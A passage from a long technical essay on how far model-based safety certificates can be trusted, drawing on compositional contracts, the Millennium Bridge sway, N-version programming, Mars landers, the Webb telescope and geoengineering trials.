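Joar Skalse, who wrote the guaranteed safe AI plan with Dalrymple and others, has argued that guarantees don't require an entirely accurate world model, citing cryptography and aircraft controllers as examples. The transfer result shows he is right. But in both examples, people have good reasons to believe the remaining errors are small. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to break the assumptions behind common ciphers, and engineers can compare an aircraft's controller with flight tests.

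Skalse also points to the plan's provision for monitoring. If the world model seems to be wrong, monitoring would switch the AI system to a safe mode in which people can disable it. Monitoring has an advantage over rules written in advance because it can work without anyone knowing what the model omits. A chemist who sees GATCCGGATC melt early in a test tube learns that the prediction has failed, even if she has never heard of crowding.

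Rajat Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, proposes a test for models that control power grids, chemical plants and similar systems. For every action, the model must either predict the result within a certified tolerance or flag that it cannot. He prefers a model with modest limits that it reliably detects to one that is more accurate on average but fails without warning. He cites two precedents. An early face-recognition program measured how badly its stored patterns reproduced an image, and rejected the image if the error was too large. A cooling controller for a data centre used about a hundred temperature sensors and an error bound that engineers could calculate before each prediction. Such bounds held only for seconds ahead and needed calibrating for each building, though seconds may be enough for a controller that keeps taking new measurements.

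An alarm helps only if there is time to act on it. The gap that triggers the alarm, plus whatever the gap grows by before the system is safe, has to be smaller than the margin:

alarm gap + growth rate × response time < m

For the battery pack, m is 8 degrees. Suppose the alarm sounds when the pack is 3 degrees hotter than predicted, and cutting the current takes effect after two minutes. If the gap grows by 1 degree a minute, it reaches 5 degrees and the pack stays within its limit. If it grows by 20 degrees a minute, it reaches 43 degrees and the pack exceeds its limit. In a lithium battery, heat can also set off reactions that produce more heat and continue after the current stops, so the battery has a safe mode only until those reactions start.

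Switching to a fallback controller can also weaken the statistical guarantee behind an alarm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that switches when its model predicts that it may spill a bottle. If the trials are exchangeable, the chance of accepting an action that causes a spill stays below a chosen level. But a robot with a fallback encounters different situations from one without. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that this can violate the exchangeability assumption in its own, similar method. Moving from simulation to hardware adds further doubt. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), in which a robot declines to act when all its options look bad, was not tested on hardware, and it treats the transfer of force limits from simulation to real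 robots as the central open question for future work.

Skalse's proposal is about an AI system that people can still switch off. A released microbe has a safe mode only if its designer builds one in, for example a gene that kills the microbe when people stop supplying a certain nutrient. The claim that this gene will work needs its own certificate, with a model of the microbe and a limit on that model's error. If a mutation disables the gene, monitoring may still detect the microbe, but there will be no safe mode to trigger.

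## Whether many local checks survive an error in the model

A microbe and the gene meant to kill it would need two certificates that fit together. A large machine could need thousands of certificates, because nobody can examine all of its states at once. A machine with ten parts, each with ten states, has ten billion possible combinations, but an engineer checking one part at a time has only a hundred states to examine. These separate checks save work only if she can use them to prove something about the whole machine.

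### Contracts between parts

Engineers connect local checks through assume-guarantee contracts. A contract lists what a part needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the part will do as long as it gets that (the guarantee). *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to the datasheets that manufacturers supply with components. A battery pack might have these three:

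| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Charger | Normal mains voltage | Current of at most 40 amps |
| Battery | Current of at most 40 amps, coolant no warmer than 30 °C | Stays below 50 °C and gives off at most 500 watts of heat |
| Cooler | At most 500 watts of heat to remove | Coolant no warmer than 30 °C |

The engineer who checks the battery can ignore how the cooler works, and anyone can later swap in another cooler with the same contract. To join the parts, she confirms that every assumption one part's contract makes about another part matches a guarantee in that other part's contract. She can then state a contract for the whole pack, which guarantees that the battery stays below 50 °C if the mains voltage is normal.

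The charger and the battery are easy to combine because the charger's guarantee holds whatever the battery does. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) discusses the simplest rule for two parts. If one part always guarantees A, and the other has property P whenever A holds, then the two together have P.

That rule doesn't allow circular reasoning, but the battery and the cooler depend on each other. If the battery overheats and the cooler fails at the same moment, neither has violated its contract, because the assumption in each contract no longer holds. Engineers can solve this by adding time to the contracts. Suppose both parts start within their limits, and each meets its guarantee in any given second as long as the other met its own in every earlier second. Then neither can be the first to fail, so neither ever fails. *Compositional Inductive Invariant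 Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts that cover every time step and proves that its rules for combining them are sound.

A sound rule derives only true conclusions from true contracts, but a contract that holds for the model of a battery may not hold for the real battery.

### Small errors that pass from part to part

Suppose the real battery gives off 510 watts of heat where the model predicts 500. If the cooler can handle 600, the error does no harm, just as a wide enough margin protects a single system. Errors cause more trouble when each part passes its error on to the next.

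Take a chain of 50 circuits, each of which should receive 5 volts and hand on 5 volts. The model of each circuit is wrong by at most ε, and a deviation in a circuit's input comes out multiplied by L. As with errors that build up in one system over time, the total after n circuits is at most

ε(Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply nε when L is 1. If ε is one millivolt, the limits are as follows.

| L | After 10 circuits | After 50 circuits |
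|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 millivolts | 10 millivolts |
| 1.0 | 10 millivolts | 50 millivolts |
| 1.1 | 16 millivolts | 1,160 millivolts |

Every circuit in the table is accurate to a millivolt when its input is exactly 5 volts. A local check that used only that input would accept all of them, although the chain with L = 1.1 could deliver 3.8 or 6.2 volts.

Tolerances in the contracts prevent this. Suppose each contract reads "if the input is within 10 millivolts of 5 volts, so is the output". A circuit with L = 0.9 turns a deviation of 10 millivolts into at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 millivolts, so it passes, and the guarantee holds for a chain of any length. A circuit with L = 1.1 could turn 10 millivolts into 12, so it fails. No fixed tolerance would work for it, because its output error can always exceed its input error. The engineer would have to give each circuit a wider tolerance than the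 one before, and the last contract would show that the whole design is inadequate.

The formula assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If they were random and unrelated, those in the chain with L = 1 would partly cancel and typically add up to about 7 millivolts instead of 50. Relying on this cancellation would be risky when one model makes all the predictions, because its errors may all be in the same direction, as they were for the DNA strands in PEG.

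A designer can also stop errors from accumulating. If every tenth circuit in the chain with L = 1.1 restores the voltage to within a millivolt of 5 volts, the error never exceeds 16 millivolts. Digital chips work on this principle. A logic gate treats any voltage above a certain level as "on" and sends out a full-strength signal, which is one reason a chip can contain billions of gates. The restoring circuit needs its own contract, because it works only if the incoming error is small enough.

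Small errors in the model therefore weaken local checking but don't make it useless. If engineers know ε and L for each part, they can use contracts with tolerances to either certify the whole design or show that it can't be certified.

### An interaction with no variable

Contracts can refer only to quantities in the model. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a software tool for working with contracts, defines them over a given set of variables. For the battery pack, these are voltage, current, heat and temperature.

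Suppose the cooler's pump also shakes the battery until a weld cracks. The model has no variable for vibration, so the cooler's contract doesn't limit it and the battery's contract doesn't assume a limit. Every local check passes, and so does the proof that combines them. Wider temperature margins wouldn't help, because vibration caused the failure.

Listing every possible interaction is impractical for a large design. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and the parts in each pair might affect each other through heat, vibration, magnetism or leaking fluid. Engineers leave out most of these interactions because experience suggests they don't matter, and that judgment is usually right.

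### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a 333-metre footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When large groups crossed, the bridge swayed sideways so much that many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. It closed two days later. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in Ingenia by Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, engineers at Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, describes what went wrong.

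The design had gone through more checks than most. According to Arup's *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, two independent teams within the firm had each analysed it, and so had another firm, Mott MacDonald. Sudjic (2016), in *The bridge that wobbled*, also mentions safety assessments, wind-tunnel tests and a giant water tank in Canada. Much of this work was accurate. The bridge's vertical movement on opening day stayed within the predicted limits, and later tests confirmed the sway frequencies the designers had calculated.

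The problem came from the walkers, who push slightly sideways with each step as they shift their weight from foot to foot. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers paid little attention to this push before 2000. It is about a tenth as strong as the downward force, and they assumed that a crowd walking out of step would have a negligible effect. The designers had allowed for some sideways force but had not anticipated that a crowd might move in time with the bridge, according to a Penn State student case study, *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*. People walk differently on a moving deck, which changes how hard they push, and the calculations did not include this effect of the bridge's movement on the walkers.

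Other bridges had already behaved this way. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 cases, including a German footbridge reported in 1972. In 1975 a crowd of demonstrators made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway, although it is a large road bridge of conventional design. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith write that such cases were not widely published and that practising bridge engineers didn't know about them. An AI system that had read the scattered reports might have included the effect in its model, but it would still have lacked a figure for the size of the force, because none of the descriptions Arup found gave one.

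### Measuring the missing force

Arup obtained that number by experiment. People walked over moving surfaces in laboratories at Imperial College and Southampton University, and crowds walked on the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. The results fitted a simple formula:

F = K × V

where F is the average sideways force from one walker, V the sideways speed of the bridge and K a constant. The force pushes in the direction in which the bridge is already moving. Ordinary damping, such as friction in the joints, opposes the movement and makes it die away, so each walker cancels a little of the damping. With N walkers, the bridge has

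remaining damping = natural damping − N × K

*Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) gives the critical number of walkers as about 165. For illustration, suppose the natural damping is 16,500 units and K, the damping each walker cancels, is 100. A crowd of 100 leaves 39% of the damping, so any sway still dies away. A crowd of 164 leaves less than 1%. With 166, the remaining damping is negative, and the sway grows until people can no longer walk normally. This calculation leaves out that a walker in the middle of a span has more effect than one near its end.

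A trial with 100 people could therefore have ended with everyone satisfied. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warn that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds does not show how it will behave at the critical number.

Arup could have repaired the bridge by stiffening it. Arup believed at the time that crowds could cause the effect at any sideways frequency below about 1.3 hertz (swings per second), and the central span's lowest was 0.49. Tripling the frequency would take at least nine times the stiffness, because frequency rises with the square root of stiffness. Arup instead added damping, mainly with 37 devices that work like shock absorbers. Engineers express damping as a percentage of the critical level, at which a disturbed structure returns to rest without swinging back and forth. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) put the original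 figure at about 1%. The repair raised it to more than 20% for the slowest sway.

*The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reports that tests with a few prototype dampers matched the engineers' predictions. Before the bridge reopened in February 2002, 700 Arup employees walked across it with all the dampers in place, and the firm's chairman told the trade magazine *Building* that it had performed exactly as expected. So the engineers could predict the sway well once their model included the missing interaction.

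### A revised explanation of the sway

Researchers still disagree about why the walkers pushed the way they did. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith thought that a small chance movement led people to fall into step with the bridge, which increased the movement and brought more people into step. Popular science writers still often give this explanation.

Engineers at the University of Bristol found that people who walk at random and just try to keep their balance can also cause a large sway. Belykh and colleagues argue that the sway starts this way, and that people fall into step only afterwards, if at all. If two people's steps are mirror images, then on a still deck one pushes left exactly as hard as the other pushes right. When the deck slides left while each is standing on one foot, one person's leg slants more and pushes harder, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. The difference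 acts in the direction the deck is moving, so the two people add to the sway without walking in step.

Belykh and colleagues simulated this with three models of walking, including one in which walkers couldn't change the timing of their steps. In all three, large movements began roughly when the total damping reached zero. Direct evidence of people walking in step is also scarce. The most definitive study they cite estimated that only 20% of the crowd on another bridge walked in time with its movement. Their case is strong, but *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still attributes the London sway to people falling into step.

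The disagreement affects which designs would receive a certificate. Walkers normally push sideways about once a second, so to fall into step with a bridge whose natural sideways frequency is 0.4 hertz, they would have to slow down by a factor of about 2.5, which hardly anyone would do. A checker that used the older explanation could therefore certify such a bridge without dampers. Belykh and colleagues call that reasoning dangerous, because walkers can add to the sway without changing pace. Arup's repair does not depend on which explanation is right, because the engineers chose the amount of damping from the measured force. A contract based on a measured relationship can hold even if the explanation for that relationship is wrong, at least within the range of the measurements.

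### One wrong assumption behind every check

Three separate analyses of the Millennium Bridge failed to predict the sway. They protected well against arithmetic mistakes, which different teams are unlikely to make in the same place, but much less well against an assumption that engineers throughout the profession shared.

Local checks that use the same physical model share its assumptions too. Suppose a machine has 100 parts and fails if any of them does. If each part has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of failing despite its certificate, the chance that the machine fails is

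1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Now suppose instead that all 100 certificates rest on one assumption, and that the machine fails if the assumption is wrong, which has a 1 in 100 chance of being the case. The chance of failure is again 1%, but the usual precautions no longer reduce it.

| Precaution | Independent errors | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Each part's certificate ten times as reliable | 0.1% | 1% |
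| A backup for every part, certified with the same model | 0.0001% | 1% |

It is better for the 100 parts to share one well-tested assumption than for each to rely on a different, poorly tested one. If each of 100 different assumptions had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 63%. But when the parts share an assumption, people may mistake 100 valid certificates for 100 pieces of evidence for the model. All of them would have passed whether or not the assumption was true, so they can't reduce the chance that the model as a whole is wrong.

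But a shared error can be easier to find by experiment. A chemist who had certified 28 strands with the dilute-solution model could have melted just GATCCGGATC in PEG, and that one failure would have cast doubt on all the other certificates.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known experiment on shared errors concerns software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the answer. Its advocates hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this. (Leveson later signed the letter against Fetzer.)

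Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and on average a version failed about 7 of every 10,000 tests.

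But the versions failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Given each version's own failure rate, independence would have led to at least two versions failing in about 127 of the million tests. At least two failed in 1,255 tests, and eight failed at once in two of them.

About half of the mistakes affected more than one version. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which some students did by calculating the angle at one point. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this. Another failed 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so contact between classmates cannot fully explain them. Knight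 and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had found the same lack of independence in 20 programs written by a process much like the one the critics recommended.

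They also denied having shown that voting is useless. A majority vote among three of their versions was wrong about 4 times in 100,000, much less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been wrong only about once in a million, so assuming independence would have understated its failure rate by a factor of about 40. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption for systems that must almost never fail. Finding out whether two programs fail together once in a billion runs would take billions of runs.

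The experiment is only an analogy for certified physical designs. It used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. The versions all did the same job, whereas local checks examine different parts of a design. The students also made their mistakes separately, while checks that use the same physical model share its errors from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't give a failure rate for local checks, but it does show that having people work separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

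The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, so people have begun to experiment with writing many versions of the same program. Someone could likewise ask ten AI systems to build separate models of a device. If the systems had been trained on the same textbooks, they might all leave out the same interaction, as the three teams of bridge engineers did.

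### What local checks need beside them

Local checking doesn't work if the model omits an interaction strong enough to matter, because making the existing checks stricter can't reveal it. It also doesn't work if all the checks share a false assumption and the resulting error is larger than the margins. In both cases, people need evidence from outside the model.

Testing the assembled whole is the most direct way to find out how its parts interact. A single trial can reveal the effect of a shaking pump or a swaying crowd, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. But the conditions have to match those of use, and engineers may not know in advance which conditions matter. A trial of the Millennium Bridge would have missed the sway if too few people had taken part, or if 2,000 people had stood still. A failed trial also doesn't identify the cause, and Arup needed further experiments to find it.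 Testing small groups of parts first makes the cause easier to locate.

Checks under different models can help if the models differ in the right assumptions. For a footbridge, one check could treat the walkers' force as fixed and another could let it vary with the deck's movement. If the two predict different amounts of sway, the engineers know what to measure. Knight and Leveson made a related point about electronic hardware, whose designers work out how backup systems could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the systems differ.

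Designers can also isolate the parts from one another. If the battery sits on rubber mounts, little vibration reaches it from the pump or from sources nobody has thought of. An engineer who wants to know what could disturb the battery then only has to find out what can get through the mounts and the casing. She can test that by shaking and heating the outside and measuring what happens inside. But isolation can create new interactions, such as when a casing sealed against water also traps heat.

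Biological parts are much harder to isolate. The genes of a genetic circuit share one cell and draw on the same supply of energy and raw materials. Together they can slow the cell's growth, an effect that the fast simulator in Flynn's study left out. A certificate for the circuit therefore needs either a model of the whole cell or a test in living cells.

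## Designs whose first real test is their use

Testing the assembled whole can reveal an interaction that nobody modelled, but people cannot test some designs under real conditions until they use them. A design is fully one-shot when it meets three conditions:

1. People cannot reproduce the full conditions of use beforehand.
2. They cannot undo a failure.
3. They cannot make a second attempt.

Three separate problems can arise when a design's first real test is its use. It may be impossible to reproduce the full conditions of use beforehand, in which case every earlier test differs from use in some way that might matter. A failure may do permanent damage. There may also be no second attempt, so any lessons from a failure come too late. Most designs that supposedly have only one chance have just some of these problems.

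| Design | Full conditions out of reach? | Failure permanent? | Second attempt ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb of 1945 | No, but officials chose not to test it in full | Yes, once dropped | No |
| Mars lander | Yes | Yes, for that lander | No, a launch is possible every 26 months |
| James Webb Space Telescope | Yes | Probably | In practice, since it cost $10 billion and took about 20 years |
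| Particles that cool the planet | Yes, for the effect on climate | Partly | No |
| Microbe that spreads in the wild | Partly | Yes, if nothing can remove it | Perhaps |

The table does not show how far the harm would reach. When a lander crashes, its owners lose money and years of work, but a microbe can harm people who never agreed to its release.

### The bomb of 1945

By mid-1944, the Los Alamos Laboratory had two models of atomic bomb, one using uranium and the other plutonium. According to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*, field tests of a uranium prototype eased doubts about that design, and officials judged a full-scale test unnecessary. They were less sure of the plutonium design and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. On 6 August an American crew dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It exploded as its designers had predicted, and between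 90,000 and 166,000 people in the city had died by the end of the year.

Officials could have tested both designs, and they spent their effort on the one whose behaviour they found harder to predict. That is a reasonable way to choose tests if people can tell which of their predictions are shaky. One correct prediction is weak evidence that they can. Someone who is right about such things nine times in ten and someone who is right six times in ten will both probably get the first one right. (The laboratories that now assess American weapons without exploding them are better placed, since they have the records of many earlier tests.)

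### Curiosity

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 using a new method called the sky crane, in which a rocket-powered stage lowered it to the ground on cables. The rover weighed about 900 kilograms, five times as much as the rovers before it. The Register's *NASA spills last details of Mars space truck trip* (2011) quotes a project official, Theisinger, admitting before launch that his team could not test the whole landing "because you can't land on Mars on the Earth".

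Mars has weaker gravity and much thinner air, so engineers tested what they could on Earth and simulated the rest. *Landing System Drop Test* (2011), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the landing, describes a sky crane trial with a second rover that stayed on Earth. Other field tests measured how well the landing radar performed. The simulation of the full descent tracked 14 separate bodies, including the parachute and the heat shield, and randomly varied 682 uncertain quantities.

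Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* compares the rover's actual descent to Mars with 8,001 simulated ones. The rover landed 2.4 kilometres from its target, and fewer than 24% of the simulated landings were closer. Most stages of the descent lasted about as long as the simulation had predicted, but the craft slowed so quickly in the upper atmosphere that one stage was shorter than in any simulated flight. The steering software corrected for the difference, which had no lasting effect.

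The error that Way considers potentially the most dangerous affected the last ten seconds. Near the ground, the software ignored four of the radar's six beams because they might have picked up the rover hanging below, so it calculated vertical speed partly from an assumed value for gravity. The simulation used 3.735 metres per second squared, while the rover measured 3.718 after landing, a difference of less than half a percent. Because of the software's own gravity error, Curiosity touched down about 0.1 metres per second more slowly than the planned 0.75. An equal error in the other direction could have brought it to its limit of 0.85 and put a heavy load on the wheels and suspension.

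The margin was therefore about as large as the error, which happened to be in the harmless direction. NASA had a more detailed gravity model before the flight but had not fully appreciated how much gravity mattered at this stage. Even that model gave 3.733, so using it would have removed only a small part of the simulation's error.

### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to test the landing system for a larger mission planned for 2020. Sending a test lander first is how a space agency can avoid having only one attempt. Schiaparelli crashed on 19 October. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the inquiry board's findings.

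Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung from side to side faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor raised a warning flag that stayed on too long. While the flag was on, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, though it was still swinging. Its estimate of the lander's tilt ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as though the lander were almost upside down.

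The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly, and the software converted it to a height with the formula

height = distance × cos(tilt)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would become a height of about −3.9 kilometres. The software checked the radar against the motion sensor, and the two disagreed. But its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from an error in the radar, and since landing was impossible without the radar, the software used the reading anyway. Because the calculated height was far below the ground, it released the parachute and ran the landing thrusters for only three seconds. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

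The engineers had not expected such violent swinging because their model did not account for how a parachute repeatedly narrows and widens at supersonic speed, which makes its pull on the lander vary sharply. The board concluded that this effect alone could explain the swinging. When NASA simulated the descent with its own, more detailed parachute model, the swinging exceeded what the sensor could measure in many of the runs.

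ESA had relied on a single end-to-end simulation to show that the landing would work. Like the simulation for Curiosity, it combined many smaller models and varied their inputs at random. Tolker-Nielsen calls this approach state of the art, but warns that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything". The simulated parachute would not have narrowed and widened with any values of those inputs.

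Specialists who examined the flight software for the board said it behaved as its designers expected. A certificate showing that it met its specification might therefore have been valid. The board recommended adding a much simpler requirement, that the calculated height can never be negative, which would have exposed the problem without any model of parachutes.

The engineers believed that the sensor's flag would last 15 milliseconds. The board thought that if it had, Schiaparelli would probably have landed and nobody would have found the other faults. ESA would then have used a faulty parachute model for its next mission, and the successful landing would have seemed to support that model.

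### The James Webb Space Telescope

The Webb telescope was too big for any rocket, so engineers folded it for its launch on 25 December 2021, and it unfolded on its way to a point about a million miles from Earth. Its sunshield, five thin sheets the size of a tennis court, had to open fully or the instruments would have been too warm to work. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) reports 344 single-point failures, meaning items with no backup whose loss would probably have ended the mission. These involved 178 release devices, 107 of which held the sunshield. All 107 released, according to NASA's *With Webb's Mid-Booms Extended, Sunshield Takes Shape* (2021).

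Kalia and colleagues estimated that each device would work with a probability between 0.9994 and 0.9996, depending on its type. If the devices fail independently, the chance that all 178 work is between

0.9994¹⁷⁸ ≈ 90% and 0.9996¹⁷⁸ ≈ 93%

The perfect deployment fits those figures but doesn't confirm them, because all 178 devices would still have released in about one attempt out of six if each had worked only 99% of the time. The evidence for the higher figures came from engineers' analysis on the ground of how the devices could fail and how often inspectors would miss a defect. The engineers had rejected the supplier's original estimate because it used no data from tests or earlier use. One device failed during testing in 2019, which led to a redesign.

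The whole observatory was harder to test than its parts. Leitner and Hyde, two NASA engineers from outside the project who assessed its risks a year before launch, explain that the unfolded observatory would not fit in a vacuum chamber, so engineers had to test the telescope and the sunshield separately. They also couldn't remove the effect of gravity from such a large, flexible structure. On the ground, gravity can tighten a cable that would be slack in space, so the sunshield might have opened in the tests only because of gravity.

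Every test of the sunshield produced some surprise that called for a repair or an improvement, and people were tempted to repeat the test until it went perfectly. But folding and handling wore out the thin sheets, and Leitner and Hyde concluded that another trial would almost certainly add risk. They put the chance that an overlooked interaction would ruin the mission at between 0.1% and 2%, which was a judgement because no similar telescope had flown before.

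### What the successes had in common

In all three successes, engineers had tested important parts thoroughly and concentrated on the points where they expected trouble. For Curiosity, one such point was the parachute, whose narrowing and widening becomes much worse at higher speeds. The rover's landing site was low, which left more air to slow down in, so engineers could reduce the parachute's planned opening speed from 2.05 to 1.70 times the speed of sound. Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about 2.05 times the speed of sound.

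Engineers can also choose designs that are easier to test. In their slides on the rover that followed Curiosity, *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation*, Villar, Giovingo and colleagues (2018) say that they try to design the landing system and its test programme together. An AI system could do the same if people made testability part of the specification. It might have to give up some performance, because designs that score best in a model are often unlike anything people have measured.

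These cases support only limited conclusions. Schiaparelli crashed despite having a shape inherited from NASA's landers and the same style of simulation as Curiosity. NASA's main advantage seems to have been its wind-tunnel and flight data on parachutes at the relevant speeds, but people found this explanation only after the crash.

A list of famous cases is also a biased sample, because people remember spectacular successes and failures but seldom hear about designs that engineers dropped when they saw no way to test them. Even if the uranium bomb, Curiosity and Webb had been picked at random, three successes would prove little. Three designs that each had a 37% chance of working would all succeed about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). All three projects also had large teams, years of preparation and long records of related work behind them, which a new kind of design from an AI system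 might not have.

### When the whole planet is the test site

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by putting tiny reflective particles, usually droplets made from sulphur dioxide, high in the atmosphere. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three co-authors argued that nobody could fully test this without doing it. *Does Testing Really Equal Deployment?* (2011) summarises their view that a convincing test would have to cover the planet because the climate is so complex and variable.

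They argue that a small release of sulphur into clean air would not show how large the droplets would grow in a real programme. An aircraft can spray a little sulphur, and scientists can watch droplets form over the next few hours. But a real programme would keep adding sulphur to air that already contains droplets, and theory predicts that the old droplets would grow. Doubling a droplet's radius makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the cross-section, so each tonne blocks about half as much sunlight.

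They also argue that natural variation would hide the effects of a small trial. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree the next year. Two eruptions in 2008 and 2009 each put up about 2 million tonnes or less, and scientists couldn't distinguish their effect on the climate from ordinary weather.

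A simple calculation shows how long a trial would have to last. Suppose a quantity varies at random by σ from year to year, and the trial changes it by s. Averaging over n years reduces the random part to σ/√n. For the change to be twice as large as the random part, the trial needs

n ≥ 4σ² / s²

Suppose full-strength injection would cool the planet by 0.5 °C and cut one region's rainfall by 5%, while global temperature usually varies by 0.1 °C and that region's rainfall by 15%.

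| Strength of the trial | Years to detect the cooling | Years to detect the change in rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 36 |
| One half | 1 | 144 |
| One fifth | 4 | 900 |
| One tenth | 16 | 3,600 |

The figures are only illustrative, and they assume that the climate responds at once, when a full response takes years. But they show why both sides can be partly right. In 2011 David Keith, Ken Caldeira and two colleagues replied to Robock's group in *Can we test geoengineering?*, which uses climate simulations to work out how strong and how long a global trial would have to be. They concluded that injection below full strength could provide meaningful tests of the climate's response within a decade. According to *Does Testing Really Equal Deployment?*, they accepted that smaller experiments could not settle what full deployment would do.

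A trial at one-fifth strength could expose a climate model that was badly wrong about global temperature. It would be much less useful for checking local rainfall, which matters more to a farmer. Simulations of 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year show less summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people. If a model had the wrong rainfall figure for one of those regions, the trial could end long before anyone noticed.

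Martin Bunzl, a philosopher and one of Robock's co-authors, compared this with medicine, where doctors can give a vaccine to one person without exposing everyone else. He wrote that nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere". Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign against such schemes, quotes the passage in *Why geoengineering is untested and untestable*.

Starting small still has an advantage, because a weak trial can be undone much more safely than a strong one. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or so. In simulations, suddenly stopping a full-strength programme makes the climate warm much faster than it would have without any injection. But stopping a trial that has cooled the planet by only a tenth of a degree can cause a rebound of only about a tenth of a degree. Stopping would not undo the effects of a harvest that failed during the trial.

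Volcanic eruptions provide some of the missing evidence without a deliberate test. *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* recommends using them to check the models, but notes that eruptions also produce ash and deliver their material in a single burst. A model could therefore predict the effects of the Pinatubo eruption well and still be wrong about how droplets grow under continuous injection.

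In 2025 ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, announced funding for small outdoor experiments on cooling the climate. In one, a balloon would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring it back down. The experiment could show how the dust changes at that height, but it is far too small to test how a lasting cloud would develop or how the climate would respond. Both sides of the earlier dispute could support it without changing their minds about the larger question.

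### Testing the parts

Engineers who can't run a full test usually start by testing components, which can correct a model's errors about each part. Like local checks, these tests miss interactions between the parts, and they also miss the effects of surroundings that the laboratory can't reproduce.

Engineers also use the model to decide which component tests they need, so an error in the model can lead them to skip an important one. Schiaparelli's simulations used a wrong parachute model and predicted swinging well within the sensor's range, so the engineers didn't treat an overload as a danger. After the supplier delivered the sensor, nobody tested how it behaved when overloaded. A simple bench test could have revealed the long-lasting flag. One remedy is to test parts well beyond the predicted conditions, especially when the prediction comes from a model that nobody has compared with measurements.

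### Scale models

A small copy can be tested as a whole, but it behaves like the full-sized object only if the important forces keep the same proportions. Engineers express these proportions as pure numbers, without units. For a ship, the Froude number governs the waves it makes and the Reynolds number governs the friction of the water:

Fr = v / √(gL)  Re = vL / ν

Here v is the ship's speed, L its length, g the strength of gravity and ν the water's viscosity divided by its density. If one of these numbers is the same for the model and the ship, the corresponding effect is proportionally the same for both.

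Suppose a ship is 100 metres long and sails at 10 metres per second, and its scale model is 4 metres long. The scale model has to move at 2 metres per second to match the ship's Froude number, but at 250 metres per second to match its Reynolds number in the same water. No speed does both, so naval engineers match the Froude number to reproduce the waves and calculate the friction separately. The trial then checks the model of the waves, but the friction calculation has to be validated in some other way.

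ESA had planned to drop Schiaparelli's parachute from high altitude below the speed of sound, but cancelled the trial. Tolker-Nielsen reports that it would not have revealed the problem anyway, because the violent behaviour appears only at higher Mach numbers (speed divided by the speed of sound). A successful drop might even have increased confidence in the faulty model.

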